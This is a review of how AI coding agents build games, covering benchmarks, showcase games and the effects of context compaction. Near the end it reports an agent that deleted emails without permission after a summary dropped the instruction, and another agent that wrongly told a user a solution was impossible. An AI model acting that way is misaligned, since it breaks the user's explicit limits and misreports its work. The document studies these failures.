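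Three of the delivered games illustrate this. *Captain2D Platformer* scored 15.2 out of 100. It compiled and started with the correct values for health and keys, but the agent had placed the character, enemies and springs below the room, so no player could reach the goal. *RollBall* scored 57.2. Its traps counted each hit correctly, but the holes were drawn in the wrong places, so a trap could catch the ball on floor that looked safe. *Relay Foundry* scored 95.7, and the evaluator completed all three orders. It lost points for faults in restarting and for buttons that crowded the signs in the game world.

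The pattern is plausible but not firmly established, because each third contains only eleven or twelve combinations and the differences within the lower two thirds are small. Completeness was the weakest part in five of the eleven low-scoring combinations that earned any gameplay points, and lifecycle was the weakest in five of the eleven highest-scoring combinations.

*SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a September test with 41 games, found almost the reverse. Omitted requirements were the most common problem for the two strongest models it tested, accounting for 36.9% of classified problems for Claude Opus 5 and 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For the weaker GLM-5.3 Flash, the most common problem was faulty game logic, at 52.2%. These are shares of each model's own problems, so the stronger models did not necessarily omit more requirements than the weaker one.

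### What happens when the specification grows

CEGame-Bench and GameGen differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of a longer specification. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it tests small and large designs the same way. All 100 designs are for two-dimensional browser games. The 50 small design documents average about 14,000 tokens, and the 50 large ones, which have more content and more interacting systems, average about 26,000. Other agents wrote these documents from short briefs. The score averages three results, from an inspection of the code, replays of set situations, and a program that plays the game and reacts to what happens.

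Across nine models, games built from large designs compiled and ran about as often as those built from small ones (94.2% versus 93.9%), but they followed the design document less closely. The average score for following the document fell from 71.1 for small designs to 51.1 for large ones, with a similar drop in all three kinds of evaluation.

| Model | Small designs | Large designs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
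| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.9 | 66.8 | 14.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.5 | 64.6 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1 | 53.4 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9 | 45.6 | 22.3 |

The three strongest models lost less than the older ones, so the penalty for size seems to be shrinking.

Lee and colleagues also looked at rules that depend on other rules. In a game about placing sensors and then running a test, for instance, the test can't start until the placement rule has changed the number of sensors. In 100 games by GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.4% of such rules passed when the evaluator judged each one separately, but only 22.7% passed when every rule they depended on also had to pass. The second figure comes from reading the code and a map of the dependencies, and a player could sometimes get past an imperfect earlier rule. Still, it supports the finding from the playthroughs that a correct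 part is of little use if the player can't reach it.

Difficulty has a similar effect in *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a May test of 111 browser games. *WebGameBench* graded each specification by its size and depth of rules before any agent saw it. Across 14 configurations, about 75% of the games in the two easiest grades were usable, meaning a player could get through the main part despite some defects. The figure fell to 52.1% in the third grade and 12.6% in the hardest, though the hardest contained only seven specifications.

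The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, made a usable game 76.9% of the time but an excellent one, which met all the main requirements, only 20.2% of the time. The 20.2% figure is probably too low, because in a sample that people also reviewed, the automatic evaluator rated as usable twelve games that the reviewers called excellent.

### What the percentages reward

Claude Opus 5 took part in four of these tests, and its results show how little a percentage means without the test behind it.

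| Test | Typical specification | What earns points | Best result | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, June | About 1,500 tokens | Requirements visible in the agent's own demonstrations, with publishable quality | 41.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, GameGen, August | About 80 tokens | Core features that work when triggered | 94.4, Claude Opus 5 | 94.4 |
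| Lee and colleagues, September | About 20,000 tokens | Rules that hold in the code, in replays and in play | 77.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.9 |
| *SWE-Game*, September | Full design document, art and a video | Mostly checks of the running game, plus its appearance | 59.7, Claude Opus 5 | 59.7 |
| Dong and colleagues, October | Design document in fifteen sections | Hidden checks with real input, plus presentation | 71.4, GPT-6 Astra | 41.5 |

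The order of the models also changes between the two tests. GPT-6 Astra is 30 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 in the October test but about two points behind it in the test by Lee and colleagues. The tests use different engines and harnesses, and either difference could affect the ranking. Claude Opus 5's October average of 41.5 combines 65.7 on Unity with 21.9 on Godot.

Scores also depend on who chooses the actions used to test the game. When Claude Opus 5 built games from full design documents in SWE-Game, it scored 91.9 for playability, which was judged from demonstrations that the agent supplied. It scored only 33.0 for mechanics, which the researchers tested with their own checks and with input recorded from a reference version of the game. Luo and colleagues found that mechanics was the strongest part, but they judged it from the agents' own demonstrations. The SWE-Game mechanics score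 may be too low, because a legitimate game with different timing could fail when tested with input recorded from another version.

Judging a game from video can miss defects. In SWE-Game, a model watching recordings detected 75.4% of the defects among 1,200 behaviours that people had labelled, while checks inside the running game detected 94.3%.

SWE-Game also compared starting points for the same 41 games. Claude Opus 5 scored 50.4 when it had to write the design document itself from a short brief, and 59.7 when given the finished document. All six models scored higher with the document, although the scoring differed slightly between the two tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.5 on repairing faults in existing games, a task closer to a single well-defined change.

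The September and October results are the most useful for judging what agents can deliver today, because they include the newest models in these tests, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The June result is already old. The leaderboard on Luo and colleagues' website lists the same seven configurations as their paper, led by Claude Opus 4.7. In GameGen, that model averaged 62.0 across completeness, richness and people's ratings, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 79.7.

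## Are the games that agents build worth playing?

Some of them are. In October and November 2026, several people reported that they, and sometimes their families, enjoyed playing games built by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Most of these accounts come from the people who asked for the games. The most systematic evidence comes from 3D GameDev Arena, which Bai and colleagues published in November. It shows that players can strongly prefer one agent's games to another's even when both agents score almost the same on functional tests, though it includes neither Opus 5.5 nor Fable 5.2.

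### Three measures of the same game

In each of the Arena's 108 tasks, an agent has to build one part of a popular commercial game in full depth. One task, based on *Crazyracing KartRider*, is to build a two-lap race against three computer-controlled drivers. Drifting around corners fills a gauge, and each full gauge gives the player a booster, up to two. The race should last two to three minutes.

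The agent gets no art, so it has to find 3D models on the web or create them with a generation service. It also chooses its own programming tools, writes a plan and tests the game in a browser. Bai and colleagues tested four models, each in a single harness, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

Functional tests check whether a game follows its rules. A separate agent writes the criteria from the specification before any game is built. In the kart race, for example, steering while the kart stands still must not fill the gauge, and pressing the booster key during a boost must not use up another booster. Every agent organises its code differently, so each game needs its own test code, but the criteria stay the same. A game that passes three of a criterion's four parts scores 75% on that criterion, and the functional score is the average over all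 criteria. The tests don't check what appears on screen, so a booster that works but is invisible can still pass.

Agent playtesting covers what the player sees. One agent lists important moments, such as entering the main scene or reaching the results screen, and another plays the game and records a few frames of each. A judging model then compares the recordings with those of four reference games to score 3D presentation, which is how well the 3D scene shows the player what is happening and what matters. The model also rates individual moments from 1 to 5 for control and flow, which together make up the playability score. Control means that the game responds clearly and promptly to an action, and flow means that the player understands the situation and knows what to do next.

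Only 37% of the recorded moments came from ordinary play. The playtesting agent reached the others using software that could set the game's state directly. A good rating for a results screen therefore doesn't mean a player could reach it.

The human votes come from blind comparisons of two games from the same task. Players can pick a winner, vote for a tie, or call both games bad.

### From votes to scores

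Bai and colleagues turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to rank competitors from contests between pairs. The model gives each competitor one number, its strength, and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Two equally strong agents each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 in strength gives the stronger agent a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The researchers choose the strengths that best fit all the votes, counting a tie or a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side. An agent's published score is its average chance of winning against the other three, multiplied by 100.

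The published scores imply a gap of about 1.5 between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. Since e^−1.5 is about 0.22, GPT-6 Astra's chance of beating Kimi K3 is 1/1.22, or 82%. By the same calculation, its chance is about 50% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 76% against GLM-5.3. The three average about 69%, which matches GPT-6 Astra's score in the table.

| Model and harness | Functional tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Human votes |
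|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi CLI | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3, Zcode | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are level on functional tests, but GPT-6 Astra does far better in the votes. Their raw win rates, 66.2% and 27.4%, show a similar gap, so the Bradley–Terry model isn't the cause. Someone choosing between the agents on functional scores alone would have no reason to expect this difference.

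Bai and colleagues conclude that the gaps between agents widen as the measures get closer to what players experience. The best and worst agents are less than 15 points apart on functional tests and playability, 35 apart on 3D presentation and more than 40 apart in player votes. Part of this widening comes from the scales, because an agent whose games were always slightly better than another's would win every vote. The 82% means that players usually chose GPT-6 Astra's game over Kimi K3's, but they may have liked it only a little more.

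A high vote score also doesn't mean that people enjoyed the games. An agent could score 69 with games that nobody would want to play again if the other agents' games were worse. The number of "both bad" votes would help show how often people disliked both games, but the researchers do not report it.

Bai and colleagues also give no total number of votes and no margins of error for the vote scores, so the ten-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is hard to interpret. If the gap is real, voters disagreed with the judging model, which rated Kimi K3's games higher on both presentation and playability. The researchers point out that the judge works from short, silent clips, whereas people play a whole session. The much larger gap between the two Codex agents and the other two is more credible, since the presentation scores divide the agents the same way. The researchers attribute this gap mainly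 to how the agents checked their work, since all four stayed on task.

### Clear menus, weak controls and unhelpful scenery

Players can usually work out where they are and what to do next (flow), but they have more trouble telling whether their actions have worked (control). Flow scored higher than control in 86% of the games, and every agent showed a similar difference. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.07 for flow and 3.49 for control, and GLM-5.3 averaged 3.51 and 2.88. About half of GLM-5.3's games scored below 3 for control, meaning the player has to search for or guess at the result of an action, or can't detect it at all.

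Bai and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from their experience with websites. A menu or a "next stage" message is a flat panel over the scene, much like part of a web page. For a sword swing to feel right, the key press, the camera, an unobstructed view and the visible effect of the hit must all work together within a fraction of a second.

This explanation is plausible, but the ratings support it only loosely. Nobody has calibrated the two scales against each other, so a 4 for control may be harder to earn than a 4 for flow. The researchers are somewhat reassured that the difference is similar in all four agents' games, but a stricter control scale would produce the same pattern. In a small check, they removed the effects that show hits and other actions from one game. The control rating fell while the others stayed the same, so it does respond to what it is meant to measure.

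Adding more objects didn't win votes. Kimi K3's games averaged 13 downloaded 3D models and 60 simple shapes, such as boxes and spheres. GPT-6 Astra's games averaged 17 shapes and GPT-6.1 Sol's averaged 8, and both averaged less than one downloaded model. A downloaded model comes with its own size and orientation, and the agent has to make it fit the rest of the scene. Bai and colleagues think this is why Kimi K3's games did better on playability than on presentation.

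Custom 3D models were even harder to use. All four agents had access to a service that generates them, but only GPT-6 Astra got any into a playable game, and it did so rarely. Asking the service for a dragon is easy, but the agent then has to check its proportions, find the point around which it should turn, and give it a skeleton so that it can move.

A sparse scene doesn't guarantee success either. GLM-5.3 used only 11 simple shapes per game, about as many as the Codex agents, but players preferred the Codex agents' games. GLM-5.3 also wrote far more code, with a median of 13,824 lines, compared with 7,572 for Kimi K3 and fewer than 3,000 for each Codex agent. These comparisons can show that more code and more scenery are not enough, but four agents are too few to show how much of either a game should have.

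### The games of October and November 2026

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, and people soon began to post games they had made with it. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) wrote about four browser games he had enjoyed. He had "vibe coded" them, meaning he told an agent what he wanted and never looked at the code.

The smallest, *Tree Appreciator*, came from a single prompt that gave the title, a 3D programming library, and the idea of appreciating differences between two trees, and asked for the game to be fun and beautiful. It shows two computer-generated trees that differ in three small ways, and the player taps each difference. Finished trees go into a collection called a herbarium. Willison found the game relaxing to play. He built *Emberwick*, a fantasy role-playing game, over several prompts, starting with a village and later asking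 for hills, a tunnel between two basements, and a cave with a sleeping troll.

In *Battle Drones*, Willison (2026) gives a longer history of another of the four games, a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*. He started it in July with Claude Fable 5, and the first version was no fun. In October he asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a massive improvement, with new graphics, new units, better balance and more varied terrain. That version looked like a real game, but he was soon bored with it. He then told the same model to "Make it a LOT more fun", and it did. By the time he published his account, the game had gone through twelve major versions and 321 commits (saved sets of changes).

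Claude Opus 5.5 produced both the dull version and the fun one, so the newer model wasn't enough by itself. Willison had to play the game, notice that it was boring and ask for something different. But his request was very short and contained no advice on designing a strategy game.

In *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, Lex Toumbourou (2026) describes making a beat 'em up, a game about fighting through crowds of enemies, for his nephew Aiden, who wanted his family as the heroes. He delivered a version in June using Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and a ready-made template. He says it worked but wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes.

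In November he gave the project to Claude Fable 5.2 before going to bed. The agent had the June version, Aiden's drawings of the heroes and villains, and access to paid services for pictures and sound. He asked for a game that felt like a modern Ninja Turtles arcade game and left most other decisions to the agent. Overnight it replaced most of the old code and generated about 175 images and 140 audio clips. It also added cutscenes, crates to smash and an ending without being asked. Toumbourou found the game a lot of fun, and Aiden said it was exactly as he had imagined.

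After the family played it together on four controllers, Aiden's brother wanted his character to have a Hulk-style smash, and Aiden wanted the most powerful weapon for himself. The best part was unlocking the puppy and the parents by beating bosses, so Toumbourou had Claude add grandparents, aunts and uncles. One prompt did produce the overnight game, which he calls a one-shot, but the family's final version also reflects their playtesting.

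*Saltline* is the best-known game of the period made from a single prompt. According to Fikar's *Claude napsal 3D střílečku v 1,4 MB HTML souboru*, Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a 3D shooter that runs in a browser. The model worked for about eight hours and used about 3 million tokens, costing roughly $550. The result is a 1.4-megabyte file that generates all its own textures and sounds. The player has to disable three relays in a rainy container port while drones and robot dogs attack.

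Anthropic makes the model, so its employee's choice of example is not independent evidence, and news coverage doesn't provide any. Fikar describes the build and the setting but gives no opinion on how the game plays. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Huit heures, c'est le temps nécessaire à l'IA d'Anthropic* (2026) has a subheading to the effect that the game isn't so different from the latest *Battlefield* or *Call of Duty*, which may be praise for *Saltline* or a joke about the other two.

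*Escape from Earth* (Salge, 2026) gives a more critical account. Salge gave Claude Opus 5.5 a three-page game concept he had written in 2005, in which the player is an alien stranded on prehistoric Earth who must help humanity advance until humans can repair the spaceship. After 17 minutes he had a complete game with every feature in the concept. He watched a friend play it, and they agreed it was too easy and offered little conflict. A second version, ten minutes later, was harder but felt too simple.

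For the third version, Salge worked out a longer design document with Claude, and the build took another 30 minutes. He calls the result respectable and was impressed overall, but he found it somewhat bloated and suspected that some elements added nothing meaningful to the main loop of play, which is a failure of unity. The agent had built what each document asked for, and most of Salge's complaints were about the design.

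### Why good games and low scores can both be real

These favourable accounts appeared in the same months as some discouraging test results. In the October test with fifteen-section design documents, for instance, the automatic player reached the ending in only 16% of runs. Several differences between the showcases and the tests could explain the contrast, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

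Newer models probably account for part of the difference. Neither the Arena nor the October test includes Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, which made most of the games that people praised. Toumbourou's project held interest for only a few minutes at first, but it provided an evening of family play after he returned to it with a newer model. In August, Willison (2026) had Claude Fable 5 build a whole game about a raccoon heist from an old tweet, and he thought it did a pretty good job. By October, he was contrasting such experiments with *Battle Drones*, which he found actually fun. These comparisons are not controlled, because the prompts, tools and starting material also changed. In the Arena, the recent models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both missed more than a third of the functional points. Willison thinks GPT-6 Astra can certainly build a game but has a weaker sense of fun than Claude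 Opus 5.5, though he calls this an impression and not a study.

A fairer comparison would have every model make the same games. Rašić does this in *Vibecode Benchmarks* with a strategy game, Minesweeper, a block-building world and a flight simulator, each made from one prompt. Claude Opus 5 made three of them in July for a total of $64, and Claude Opus 5.5 made the same three in September for $39. Anyone can play the games, but Rašić doesn't score them, so the comparison shows falling costs more clearly than rising quality.

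The evidence that longer runs produce better games is weak. *Saltline* took eight hours and Toumbourou's game took a night, while the October test allowed one hour. But most agents in that test stopped early, and *Escape from Earth* was playable after 17 minutes. Within the Arena, more time didn't bring more votes. After Bai and colleagues adjusted for the speed of the models, Kimi K3's median build took 7.1 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 2.7. Builds that became playable also used 20% to 30% fewer tool calls than builds that stalled. A game with hundreds of images may need a long run, but nobody has given the same agent a short and a long time limit for the same game and asked people which version they enjoyed more.

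Freedom to choose the design is a stronger candidate. The prompt for *Tree Appreciator* let the agent decide what the trees looked like, how they differed and what happened after each round, so it could avoid anything it couldn't do well. A detailed design document takes away that choice. Agents lose more points as design documents grow, and the best agents deliver nearly all the expected features when the request is only a few sentences long. This evidence is indirect because it concerns features, not enjoyment. Some evidence also points the other way. In SWE-Game, agents scored higher with a finished design document than when they had to write their own, and Salge got his best version after he had written more down.

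The games on display are certainly selected, but nobody knows how much this matters. Fable52.games' *Fable 5.2 Games Arcade* shows 32 browser games, most of them made from a single prompt, and invites submissions. If 1,000 people each asked for a game and one in twenty turned out well, a gallery could show 50 good games, and visitors would learn nothing about the other 950. ifanr's *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026), a Chinese article on why new models are released with games, notes that games are easy to share and that the retries, costs and failures behind a demonstration need to be visible too.

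Some showcases have been videos, which make selection even easier because their makers can leave out whatever doesn't work, such as a door that doesn't open. GRYOnline.pl's *Nowy model sztucznej inteligencji tworzy całe „gry” w ciągu jednej nocy* reported on videos of games by Claude Opus 5.5, including imitations of *Dark Souls* and *Super Mario Bros.* Willison, Toumbourou, Rieseberg and Salge published games that others can try, and Willison and Toumbourou also described the dull versions that came first.

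The two groups of results also use different standards. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from the Arena, where GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 earned the same functional score but players preferred GPT-6 Astra's games by a wide margin. Toumbourou's family judged their game by whether they enjoyed it. A functional test would have ignored the unrequested crates and cutscenes and deducted points for every small rule the agent got wrong. The family also appeared in the game, which gave them reasons to like it that strangers would not share.

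However, enjoyment depends partly on correctness, because a player who can't leave the first room will soon stop having fun. Such faults are less likely in small games with short sessions. A person who is present can also ask for a fix, as Toumbourou did, but agents in the October test had no such help.

### Originality and lasting appeal

Neither the Arena nor any of these accounts measures originality. The Arena's tasks all come from successful commercial games, so an agent gets no functional points for a new idea. Players might vote for a version because it has a new idea, but both versions they compare are based on the same borrowed design.

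The showcases also borrow heavily from existing games. Parker (2026), in *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche*, traces a sudden wave of browser versions of existing games, and of mods that put one game inside another, to the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Publishers responded with many takedown notices. Porting a game can be difficult programming, but it shows little about an agent's ability to design one, because the original developers already designed it. Salge says he tried a new game after hearing that Anthropic had stopped Claude from simply recreating existing ones.

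Even in the original projects, people supplied much of what was distinctive. Salge had thought of the stranded alien two decades earlier. Aiden drew the heroes and the twelve bosses, and his first plan already included the features his family liked best, the puppy rescue and the unlockable parents. The agents added a great deal around these ideas, including some good surprises. Willison now considers it easy to build a game that plays well, and thinks the new challenge is finding novel and delightful concepts.

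There is even less evidence about how long the games stay interesting. Arena voters compare two games after playing them once, and many tasks are short by design. The kart race lasts two or three minutes, and a duel based on *League of Legends* lasts eight to fifteen. Toumbourou's family played from the afternoon into the evening and kept asking for new characters. That is a good sign for a birthday present, but commercial developers would want to know how many strangers come back after a week or a month. None of these sources reports that for any game.

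## Do agents lose the thread because their context is limited?

Agents rarely forget which game they are building, even in runs that last for hours. But they can forget smaller things, such as an instruction to leave a file alone or the reason for an early decision. Nobody has measured how many of the faults in finished games come from this forgetting.

Suppose an agent decides early in a build that the character in its platformer can hold one dash charge, and three hours later it draws a counter with two icons. Its limited context could explain this in three ways. The project may have outgrown the context window, so the rule was no longer in it when the agent drew the counter. The rule may have still been in the window, but the model overlooked it among hundreds of pages of other text. Or compaction may have replaced the early history with a summary that left the rule out. A larger window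 would solve the first problem, but the model could still overlook the rule, and a summary could still omit it.

### How much text a build produces

GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and most of the company's other recent models, and 200,000 for the rest. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists up to a million for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM-5.3.

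A small game fits easily into such a window. A large design document from Lee and colleagues and the code of GPT-6 Astra's median game in 3D GameDev Arena would together take up perhaps 61,000 tokens, about 6% of the window. The history of the work takes up far more, because it includes every file the agent opened, every error message and every browser log.

Bai and colleagues found that an average Arena build by GPT-6 Astra took in 5.15 million tokens of new text, about five times the context window. Because the harness resends the history with every call, the model also re-read 200.46 million tokens from the provider's cache, or each new token about 39 times on average.

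This ratio also shows how quickly text leaves the context. The median build took 1,044 calls. If new text had arrived evenly and nothing had dropped out, the model would have re-read the average piece about 520 times. The actual figure was 39, so a typical piece of text stayed in the context for only about 4% of the build. One reason is compaction, which happened several times per build. Another is that the main agent delegated work to sub-agents, which have their own, shorter histories. Harnesses also tend to compact well before the window is full, as *Slipstream* (2026) notes, because long inputs can make models less accurate.

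The cache makes this affordable. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for new input and $1 per million for cached input. At these basic rates, the input for an average build would cost about $250, compared with more than $2,000 if every token were new. Both rates double for prompts above 272,000 tokens, which is another reason to keep histories short. Cached text still counts towards the context window, so caching saves no space.

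The work of building a whole 3D game doesn't fit in a million-token context window. Anthropic made windows of that size generally available in March 2026 and wrote in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that long-context work no longer needed lossy summaries, which may be true of jobs that do fit.

Limited context can't explain all the failures, because agents also fail in much shorter runs. Bai and colleagues report SWE-Game runs of 57 to 111 tool calls. If each call adds about 5,000 tokens, as in GPT-6 Astra's Arena builds, 111 calls would add about 550,000, which would fit in Claude Opus 5's context window. Yet the games it built for SWE-Game fell well short of their design documents. Even in the tiny games used by Che and colleagues, the best agents failed more than a third of the tasks.

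### Text that fits but goes unnoticed

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made this problem widely known. As *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) recounts, models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 answered best when the fact they needed was near the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle.

Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's eight-needle test hides eight similar passages in a long text. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with texts of 512,000 to a million. In March, the top score among frontier models on the same type of test was 78.3% at a million tokens, by Claude Opus 4.6. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, the standard test of long inputs, as largely saturated for the best models, though they can still improve on a newer test, OOLONG.

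A model must use a passage correctly as well as find it, and researchers disagree about why accuracy falls as inputs grow. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the drop to length itself. In one experiment, the researchers added up to 30,000 tokens of filler and prevented the model from attending to any of it, so the filler only increased the distance between the question and the material needed to answer it. Scores still fell by at least 7.9%.

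Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that conflicting content does more of the damage. Each test hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. A language model gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches what is needed next, then turns the scores into shares of attention:

attention on the fact = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + …)

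Here s₁ is the score of the needed fact, and the other scores belong to the rest of the text. If the fact contributes 100 to the sum and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens contributes 0.01, the fact receives 100/110 of the attention, or 91%. A single conflicting statement that matches equally well adds another 100 and reduces the fact's share to 100/210, or 48%.

The results fit this account. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. When Liu replaced the filler with other secret codes, including different codes for the river, accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

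Liu also repeated the experiment with hidden filler. On the secret codes, hiding 32,000 tokens lowered scores by 46 percentage points, although the same filler did no harm when the model could see it. Hiding text leaves a long gap in the numbers that mark each token's position, and models don't encounter such gaps in training, so the method may exaggerate the effect of length. Length could still hurt reasoning, because Liu reproduced the earlier loss on general knowledge questions but had no comparison with visible filler beyond 4,000 tokens. The models tested on the secret codes also had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that build games.

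If large models behave similarly, they can't reliably look up facts in the history of a long build, because it contains many versions of the same fact. After a designer cuts the number of dash charges from two to one, the context still contains the old file, along with plans and test results that mention two charges. The agent can avoid the conflict by reopening the current file, if it realises that it should.

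Qin and colleagues studied how the position of the evidence affects accuracy. They measured how widely the relevant passages were scattered:

dispersion = irrelevant text between the first and last relevant passages / all irrelevant text

Dispersion is close to 1 when two relevant sentences are at opposite ends of a document, and 0 when they are next to each other. The researchers collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. As the texts got longer, accuracy fell sharply on questions with scattered evidence but changed little when the evidence was in one place.

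The control code alone shows what the dash key does, but the information about which parts of the game depend on the number of charges is scattered across the control code, the counter, the levels and the save file. The study doesn't prove that scattering causes the errors, and the average effects were modest. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile in any one of length, amount of evidence, dispersion or number of reasoning steps went with a drop of one or two percentage points.

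How well a model uses a long input also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. A million-token window therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can reason about a million tokens as well as it can find a sentence among them.

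### What compaction removes

A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the problem mathematically, using C for compaction and H₁ and H₂ for two different histories:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Two builds might both be summarized as having a working save system, even though only one saves the dash charges. An agent with only the summary can't tell which build it has. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later compaction works from the previous summary, so it can only discard more.

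An agent working on a real project can also open the project's files, so it can check the save code directly. Agents appear to do this. On short programming tasks in *CliffCompaction* (2026), Kimi K2.7 averaged 10.9 rereads of files per task when it had the full history, and about 13.3 when it worked from summaries.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested the effect on longer jobs by varying the point at which compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two OpenAI models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average when compaction began at 160,000 tokens, and no more than about twice when it began at 380,000. One of the jobs resembles building a game from a specification, because the agent had to write a whole program that behaved like an existing one without seeing its code.

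Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction when reproducing research papers, scoring 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. It did not do worse with early compaction when writing programs. If games behave like these programs, frequent compaction does little harm to features an agent has already saved in its files. However, the researchers used only a few tasks, and none was a game.

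Instructions that exist only in the conversation are lost more often. The program-writing task came with three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than the OpenAI models.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real programming sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction.

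| Type of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone or avoid | 36.8% |

Compaction replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary meant to help it continue the work. The summary may omit an instruction such as "don't change the second level" because the agent can continue without it. The agent then can't recover the instruction from the code, as it could if the user had asked for a dash and the agent had added one. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes the same problem in everyday programming, where compaction can erase preferences the user gave earlier.

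In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that summaries kept only 17% of the inserted instructions, compared with 81% in the real sessions. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or open models, and they placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated text.

One experiment tested whether an agent behaves differently when its earlier context is compacted into a summary that may omit instructions. The agent, built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting any. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

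### Losing a decision before it reaches a file

Agents can also lose decisions when their context is compacted. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B was writing an extension for Pi, the harness it worked in. The user wanted to copy text from Pi without stray line breaks. The agent found that it could intercept Pi's own copy function and decided to do so, but its context was compacted before it had written any of the extension's code. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the better solution was impossible.

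The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing only how they shortened the history. They counted a run as a success if the agent then built the solution it had chosen.

| What the agent had after that moment | Runs that kept the decision |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| Its own earlier messages word for word, plus a tool for searching the history | 24 of 35 |
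| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A shortened digest, plus a search tool | 12 of 35 |

A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had the same problem when it took over the session. It kept the decision in 14 of 20 runs when given a version of the word-for-word record, but in none of 20 when given a model-written summary. Every summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function.

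Woolford and Suzuki designed the method that did best, but they registered their predictions in advance, and the AI models that scored the results weren't told which method had produced them. A bigger limitation is that they studied a single session, chosen because compaction had gone wrong in it, so their experiment shows that a summary can reverse a decision, but not how often this happens.

A game designer makes many such decisions before any code exists. An agent might plan to keep crystals rare so that players save their charges for the chasm, then remember how many crystals to place but forget why. The next time it adjusts the difficulty, it could add crystals everywhere without noticing that players no longer have a reason to save their charges. This may be one way a game loses its unity while all its parts still work, although no study has tested it.

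### Notes and searchable histories

Saving an agent's full history in a file only helps if the agent opens the file at the right time. When Salle and colleagues gave agents such a file, no model did clearly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Putting the saved material back into the context has worked better. Wang and colleagues extracted users' standing instructions before each compaction and attached them to the summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, and models followed them in at least 93% of test questions. Reminders don't always work, though. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

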